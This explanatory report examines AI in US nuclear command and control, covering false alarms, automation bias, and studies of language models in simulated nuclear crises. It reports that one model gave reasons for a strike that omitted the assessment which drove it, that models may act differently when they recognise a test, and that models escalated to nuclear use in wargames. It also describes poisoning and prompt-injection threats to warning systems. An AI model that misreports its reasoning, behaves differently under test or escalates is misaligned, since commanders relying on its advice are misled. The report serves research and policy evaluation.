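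Nobody knows how strongly Russia or China would react. Harrison expects Russia to invest in decoys and extra warheads and China to continue its build-up. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official, argued at the CSIS event that Golden Dome could lead to talks with both. Missile defence could also reduce the pressure to launch on warning. Senator Deb Fischer said at the Reagan Foundation forum that a working shield gives the president time to decide how to respond. A president who expects the interceptors to stop a single missile has less reason to retaliate before it lands.

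Michael's conclusion is therefore reasonable when several sensors have confirmed an attack, the warheads are already coasting towards the United States, and a commander has switched on the automatic mode. It is much weaker for a lone rocket in its first two minutes of flight on an ordinary day, when 90 seconds is most likely to be the real limit. His other example in the podcast, a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, is easier to defend, and the 2023 directive already exempts it from senior review if an operator supervises it. Anthropic's stated objection was that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That is a strong objection to putting an LLM in charge of firing, but it has little bearing on Phalanx or a Kalman filter, because neither needs a language model.

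## Using AI to judge whether an attack is real and to advise leaders

By the end of step 2, trackers and classifiers have turned sensor readings into a list of objects with predicted impact points. The list doesn't show whether the country is under attack, because a missile test, a space launch, a broken circuit and a real attack can all produce similar entries. Officers must decide at step 5 which of these caused the entries, and tell the president at step 6.

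The officers check whether the sensor behind the alert is working and whether a second kind of sensor has detected the same object. They also consider whether the other country announced a launch, whether its forces are moving, and whether a crisis gives it a reason to attack. NORAD then states how confident it is that North America is under attack. Other commands also contribute. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Space Command manages the sensors worldwide, and missile threat assessment is one of Strategic Command's six assigned responsibilities.

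Most warnings stop there. A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 warnings between January 1979 and June 1980 that were serious enough for crews to evaluate as a possible attack, or about two a week. When a warning does go further, the president hears a few sentences, which an LLM might have helped write, and a statement of confidence, but does not see the radar returns or hear the crews' doubts.

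### What officials want and what is in use

Most of what US officers have said publicly about AI in NC3 concerns the future. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several of their statements. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". As an example, he said a month later that if a president asked how to carry out some action, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order to the forces, and Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. The officers all said that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

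Neuman also warned that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and that nobody could tell from the output whether the data had been corrupted. He proposed that a person check that the data is right. That person would therefore need access to the original data.

Hays describes how computers processed radar data for air defence in the 1950s, and how satellites in the 1970s picked out missile plumes by automatically recognising their infrared signatures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that "simpler forms of AI" are now used in areas including early-warning sensors. But Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The two accounts probably differ mainly in what they count as AI, since a classifier inside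 a sensor is very different from a model that advises a commander.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although they report progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has nevertheless announced that it will develop software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has said that the Pentagon is integrating AI while it modernises its nuclear forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. This could mean anything from sensor software to repair records.

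Nuclear forces may well use AI on repair records first. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance and operational planning as areas where AI could make the nuclear forces more efficient. A mistake in a maintenance forecast can be serious, but engineers have days to find it.

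There is no public evidence that an LLM is used to help judge whether the United States is under attack. Most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is secret, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to think none is used than it would be for a civilian system.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Crews contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended within minutes, though fighter aircraft had already taken off.

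On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed a few submarine missiles and then many more, while displays at other command posts showed different numbers. The warning network constantly sent test messages that should have shown zero missiles, but the defective chip mentioned earlier replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Crews again asked the sensor stations, which reported no launches. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to the chip.

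On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American ICBM and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He reported a false alarm before ground radars could have confirmed an attack, and the radars later detected nothing.

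On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, but within minutes radar crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

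In the two American cases, the sensors worked and the error arose between them and the display. The crews found it by checking the sensors directly. An LLM that summarised warning data would also sit between the sensors and the crews, so the crews would still need direct access to the sensor data. In 1983 the sensor itself gave a false reading. In 1995 the radar correctly detected the rocket, but the crews had not received the written notice of its launch.

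These four cases are encouraging about human judgment, but they are a biased sample. A crew or leader who acted on a false alarm would probably have started a war, so the sample includes only cases where people held back. It therefore can't show how often people would fail.

### Why the second source must be independent

The danger of relying on one alert follows from how rare attacks are. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that at any given check of a sensor, the chance that an attack is under way is one in a million. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. The odds that an alert is real are then

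odds after the alert = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

which is 1/1,000,000 × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001), or about 0.01. It may be easier to see this by counting. In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of the alerts would be real.

A second sensor with the same error rates can change this completely, but only if its false alarms have different causes.

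| Alerts received | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sensor only | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Both sensors, with independent errors | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Both sensors, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | about 2% |

Even a small amount of repetition matters. If the second sensor repeated only 1 per cent of the first one's false alarms, there would be about 100 shared false alarms compared with 98 real attacks, so an alert from both sensors would mean a roughly even chance that the attack was real.

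Now suppose that one LLM reads both the satellite and radar feeds and writes a single summary. Its readings of the two feeds are not independent, even if the sensors are. If the model mistakes exercise data for live data, as the NORAD computers in effect did in 1979, it may do so in both feeds and write that two sources confirm an attack. A commander who trusted that summary would believe that the chance of a real attack was 99 per cent when it was closer to 2 per cent.

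Using a different model for each feed would help, though perhaps less than expected. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. These were exam-style questions, not radar tracks, but developers train many models on similar text, and the models could also make the same mistakes on warning data. It is safer to show crews each sensor's own report next to the summary, and never to count the summary as another source.

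The example also shows how a correct number can mislead. "The system is 99 per cent accurate" and "there is a 1 per cent chance that this alert is real" can both be correct descriptions of the first sensor. A president with a minute to listen could easily take the first statement to mean that an attack is almost certain. If a summary of warning data gives a percentage, it should therefore give the chance of an attack and state the assumptions behind it.

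### How readily people believe a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. A survey experiment with 113 people tested it in a situation modelled on Petrov's. Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

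Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an LLM trained on military data but was written by the experimenter. For one group it was reliable in all four practice crises, and for the other it failed badly once. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a strike. Of the people whose AI had always been right, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail.

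The percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the threefold difference is imprecise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment can't separate trust in machines from trust in any adviser with a good record. The more useful result may be that a single visible failure removed the effect.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for officers, a short introductory course could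 lead them to rely on AI too much.

Newer experiments have used advice from real LLMs, mostly outside defence. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with training in AI, patient cases along with an LLM's recommendations. Doctors who received correct recommendations scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. Also in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 members of the public and found that an LLM's explanations made people rely more on its answers, right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the LLM also gave its sources.

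These participants are only a rough stand-in for a warning crew. In the Petrov-style experiment, 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Real crews rehearse constantly, work in teams, follow checklists, and know that their equipment produces false alarms. But training doesn't make people immune to the bias, as the doctors' results suggest and the Patriot crews' mistakes in 2003 showed. In a flight simulator in the 1990s, airline pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine even though the other instruments showed no fire. Officers may also have years of good experience with a system, which could strengthen their trust in it, whereas the survey participants had four practice rounds. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists and that experience of failure can reduce it, but poor evidence of how large it would be at NORAD.

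An AI system that removed most false alarms would also give crews less practice in recognising them, and each correct warning would make crews more likely to believe the next false one. Commanders could compensate by inserting realistic AI failures into exercises, much as the experiment did.

### What a fluent summary can hide

LLMs sometimes produce false statements worded as confidently as true ones. When processing warning data, an LLM could invent a second radar track or a launch site that no sensor reported. Newer models make this kind of error less often, but that also gives readers less reason to check the output.

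Omissions may be harder to notice. After two rounds of summarising, a report that one radar has a weak, unconfirmed track could become "radar has detected a track", and every remaining word would still be true. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten LLMs and found that they were nearly five times as likely as human-written summaries to state a conclusion more broadly than the original did. Better models have since replaced those ten, and scientific texts differ from warning reports. But step 5 depends on the kind of qualifications that the models dropped.

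A model's explanation of its reasoning isn't a reliable check on its output. In a second part of the Petrov-style experiment, GPT-3.5 faced the same five crises as the human participants. In the fifth, it struck first in nine of ten runs when it received the false assessment and in none without it. In five of those nine runs, it cited the warning indicators to justify the strike and didn't mention the assessment, which had evidently changed its choice. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and how newer models behave in crises is a separate subject. But the result shows why crews should check a model's summary against the sensor records, not against its account of its reasoning.

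An adversary could also cause errors deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists lists poisoned training data, which can plant a hidden fault that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses, and prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. An adversary can write text that reaches a model through foreign news, intercepted messages and launch notices. Such an attack could make a harmless launch look hostile, or the reverse. Hays adds that allies share warning data, so a false positive could spread from one country's system to another's and then return as apparent confirmation. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports a related point from Correll about protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions.

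All these errors are difficult to measure because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Developers have recordings of test flights and space launches, and simulations of attacks, but a model may do well on the simulations because it has learned how the simulator behaves. False-alarm rates are easier to measure because peacetime provides real data, but engineers need a lot of it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 checks, they need about 30,000 independent checks with no false alarms. To show that a second source repeats less than 1 per cent of the first source's false alarms, they would need about 300 false alarms from the first source, none of them repeated by the second. Collecting 300 would take three years at the rate of serious warnings in 1979 and 1980.

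### Intelligence tools outside NC3

LLMs could influence step 5 even if a government kept them out of every NC3 system. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from direct authority over weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations in conventional wars, and that the same tools could affect how leaders interpret a warning.

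The probability example shows how strong this influence could be. The one-in-a-million figure was the chance of an attack before any sensor raised an alert, and in practice officers would take it from intelligence. If an analyst's report, drafted with an LLM, wrongly persuaded them to raise that figure to one in a thousand, the same single alert would give a 91 per cent chance of a real attack instead of 1 per cent, even though the warning system had not changed and an inspection would find no fault in it.

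Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence they are based on. Planners of a conventional strike usually have more time to verify intelligence than a missile-warning crew would.

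Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort and would help a commander see which statements to check first. It would work less well when the AI's influence is indirect. An analyst may use an LLM's summary of one report to write a second, and by the third report nobody may remember that an LLM was involved. The disclosure would have to stay with the information as it moved from one report to the next.

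### The case for AI, and how to test it

Software could also catch mistakes that people miss. Agahi describes systems that compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or check sensor readings for patterns that indicate a fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Scharre and Depp, War on the Rocks, 2024) argued earlier that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if its designers accounted for the strengths and limits of both humans and machines.

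The four false alarms are a fair test of this argument. A simple program that compared the displays with the sensors' output would have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 without machine learning. A classifier given the sun's position might have recognised the reflections of 1983. An LLM would have been most useful in 1995, when the notice of the rocket launch was in the wrong office. Current models are good at reading thousands of notices and matching one to a radar track, and an officer can verify the match in seconds by reading the notice.

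AI could also save time. If it cut the first assessment in Blair's timeline from three minutes to one, a president facing a Russian ICBM attack would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. The extra two minutes would reduce the risk of error only if people used them to wait for the radar data or to question the warning.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose measuring the overall risk with a method used to regulate the safety of nuclear power plants. Analysts draw an event tree that begins with a fault, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and estimate the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below, for instance, one in ten million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the fault occurs once a year, other systems miss it one time in 100, operators miss it one time in 100, and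 leaders then launch one time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in ten million a year. But if the operators read the same faulty summary and miss the error half the time, the risk is 50 times higher. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that states may be unable to calculate the total risk with confidence.

A direct test could at least measure how well operators perform with the AI system. Experimenters would randomly assign trained warning crews to work with or without it, and give both groups the same mix of recorded false alarms, simulated attacks, broken sensors and planted text. They would record how often each group missed an attack or reported one that wasn't there, how long each took to reach the right answer, and whether events that crews rated 90 per cent likely to be attacks turned out to be attacks nine times in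 ten. In the AI group, they would also count how often crews accepted wrong advice and rejected good advice. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since a real warning may come in the middle of the night.

The AI system would pass if its crews made fewer errors of both kinds, including in the runs where the system failed. A system that reduced errors on average but left crews unable to correct its mistakes would not be worth using, because the harm from one uncorrected false alarm could outweigh the benefit of years of faster and tidier reports.

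## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A model that helps a warning crew at step 5 could also draft the options that a president hears at step 6. If the model favoured threats or restraint, that would matter even if every fact in the briefing were right. Researchers can't observe this in a real nuclear crisis, so they put models into simulated ones and count how often the models choose each action.

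### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran a wargame, a simulated conflict with fixed rules, among eight invented nations. In each run, one of five models played all eight nations. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. Each simulation began from calm, an invasion or a cyberattack and covered 14 days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then summarised the day's events as the starting point for the next. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each simulation ten times.

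All five models escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, but nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and none of the models' simulations ended with less tension than they had at the start of the two simulated weeks.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly shifted the models' choices. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the numbers are out of date, but later researchers still use the study designs.

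### Twenty-one games between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 but a much larger army.

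In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action had a number between −95 and 1,000, which was hidden from the models. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was an accident.

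Each model played a side 14 times, including both sides of its game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of times each model reached or passed a given step.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Limited nuclear use | Threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

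News reports often quoted a figure of 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for signals and threats. In Payne's paper, the two sides exchanged nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the step for limited nuclear use in the same share. The second figure may be slightly too high, because a threat against cities ranks above limited use on the scale, so a model that made the threat without firing anything would also count as having used a weapon. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

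All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in a scenario described as one in which the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of accidents, after choosing a "final warning" in one game and several battlefield strikes in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main results attribute them to the accident rule. Accidents were common because the 10 per cent risk on each nuclear-level move accumulated. A game with 20 such moves has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 86 per cent of games in Payne's tournament had one.

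Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 appearances, but that is weak evidence that it never would. If the appearances were independent, a model that started such a war 19 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of starting none in 14. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when it was losing. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear pressure seldom worked, as the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

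When a model gives advice, its forecasts may matter more than its moves, because any list of options depends on a guess about how the other side will respond. Between 51 and 66 per cent of forecasts, depending on the model, came within 50 points of what the opponent did. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to overestimate its opponents' restraint. Before one of GPT-5.2's largest escalations, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still forecast another threat.

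### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games were long, with up to 40 turns and no deadline, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its long games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. TheVM median of its highest escalation step rose from 175 (moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward) in long games to 900, close to the top of the scale, in games with a deadline. It reached limited nuclear use in one of its six appearances in long games and in all eight with a deadline. Claude won every long game against other models but only two of six with a deadline, although it escalated about as far in both.

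These deadlines were limits on turns, so they show how a model plays when the end of the game is near, not how well it works in a hurry. The deadline games also used different stories. In one, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. GPT-5.2 might have responded to this wording more than to the deadline. Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the two, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause. Running the same story with and without a deadline would show whether he is right. Either way, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the long games would have thought it far more restrained than it was in the short ones.

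### The same question, five times over

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions instead of a few long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how strongly to oppose another country's programme. The team turned all 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave 380,560 responses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). Scale AI built the benchmark with CSIS, partly to study how to evaluate models before they inform real decisions (*Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026).

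In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses of action: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

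The models often answered the same prompt differently from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Testing a model once can therefore be misleading. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear option in any run, a tester who asks once will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it 33 per cent of the time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

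The choice of country had a larger effect than wording that raised the stakes. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of choices for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The researchers also added sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

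A model's answers on one subject poorly predicted its answers on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. Every model almost always answered no when asked whether to build nuclear weapons.

The multiple-choice format limits what these numbers show, because a model could not ask for more information, consult allies or make a conditional offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All of those 14 arms control responses proposed conditional cooperation. The benchmark is also only in English, has no correct answers, and includes no human responses for comparison.

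### Asking in Japanese

Changing the language can have a much larger effect than the added sentences did. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its rival doesn't. The adviser chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that wins the game, and the rival can't retaliate. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so every model faced the same history, and varied only whether Alpha was losing, level or winning. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times per scenario in each of four languages.

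| Launches in English → in Japanese | Alpha is losing | Level | Alpha is winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Switching from English to Japanese affected only models that sometimes did not launch in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. French had no consistent effect. It cut Sonnet's launch rate in the winning scenario from 40 per cent to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 per cent to 100.

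Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, using Sonnet in the winning scenario. When the question was in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. When the question was in Japanese, the rates were 80 per cent and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning therefore affected the launch rate more than the language of the question did. But with the English question, adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. This instruction had no strategic content, yet it had a larger effect than switching to Japanese did in the main experiment.

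In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "genocide", compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent drew up the word list after reading the outputs and doesn't claim that the words caused the restraint. The proposed explanation is that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

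Results on newer models are scarce and informal. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post from November, describes a crisis in which the model leads a country at war. An enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of the country's civilians, and destroying it in time would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 of 32 when they were French, 21 when they came from an invented country, and 27 when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and in none when the countries were swapped. The samples are small and the strike isn't a nuclear launch, but the gaps are too wide to be chance. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5.

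### Reducing escalation with a setting or a sentence

Wording can also push a model away from escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm-start version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tested two ways to reduce escalation that need no technical skill, and ran each version ten times.

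The first was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the usual temperature of 1, the average escalation score per nation was 6.37. It fell by 38 per cent at 0.5 and by 48 per cent at 0.01.

The second was to add at most 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. A summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model for private notes on balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28 per cent, and asking for notes on ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57 per cent. With the de-escalation notes, violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six to none across the ten runs.

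Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. They acknowledge that they tested one model in one game, and that the score doesn't show whether the nations achieved anything besides avoiding escalation. A country could therefore score very well by surrendering on the first day.

Lower temperature also doesn't favour peace as such. When a choice comes down to two options, the setting T changes the odds between them in this way:

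odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Lower temperature reduced escalation in this game because it makes a model's most likely choices even more likely, and Mistral's were fairly mild. If a model chooses the harsher of two options 10 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to about 1.2 per cent. If it chooses the harsher option 60 per cent of the time, the same change raises that to 69 per cent. Lower temperature could therefore make nuclear threats more regular in a model that leans towards them.

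The added sentences are more promising because they changed what the model considered before acting, but they are easy to leave out or reverse. If 50 words can make a model much less likely to escalate, a commander's request for "decisive" options might undo the effect.

### From simulated choices to real advice

All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended a nuclear launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's escalation scenarios. In Payne's study, it went as far as limited nuclear use in most of the games it played, but never chose all-out war. A model's rate of escalation therefore varies with the test, and no single rate would carry over from a game to a real crisis.

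Much of the difference probably comes from the rules. In Payne's game, a more aggressive move gained more territory whatever the opponent did, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. In Touchent's game, launching was always the winning move. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players could write any move they liked and set their own goals. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them gained new nuclear weapons. Giving that country the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. The researchers ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the contrast with Payne's results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*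 describes other simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and stalemates were common.

The rules alone don't explain the escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's long games, under the same scoring rules that Claude had used to win, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The effect of an explicit goal is also concerning, because governments give their staff goals like "settle this on our terms".

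Role-play may have contributed too. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that escalated may have been playing the part well. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, add that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data. Models can also repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened before. These are good explanations, but they don't make the behaviour harmless. A model advising a real government would have learned from the same texts, and an official could easily ask it to think like a tough negotiator.

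A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Some of the models that launched in the game might therefore refuse in a real crisis. But a refusal would be of little use to a president who needed options, and a military customer would probably ask for a version that doesn't refuse. A model could also look safer than it is if it recognises that its restraint is being tested. Researchers could measure the effect by presenting the same decision both as a game and in realistic message traffic.

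Models' sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say how any of them generally behaves. According to Elbaum and Panter, an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, whereas in the 2026 benchmark the United States had the lowest share of nuclear options. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so perhaps neither pattern will last. The instability is still a problem for anyone who wants advice, because two officers who describe the same crisis in slightly different words shouldn't get opposite recommendations.

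None of the three 2026 studies included human players, so they can't show that models escalate more than people would. The fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 doesn't settle whether people would be far more restrained than Payne's models in these games. Real leaders don't win points for territory, and League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action too. Payne adds that the historical record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. The studies can still show faults that don't depend on a human comparison, such as a model contradicting itself or changing its advice when a country's name changes.

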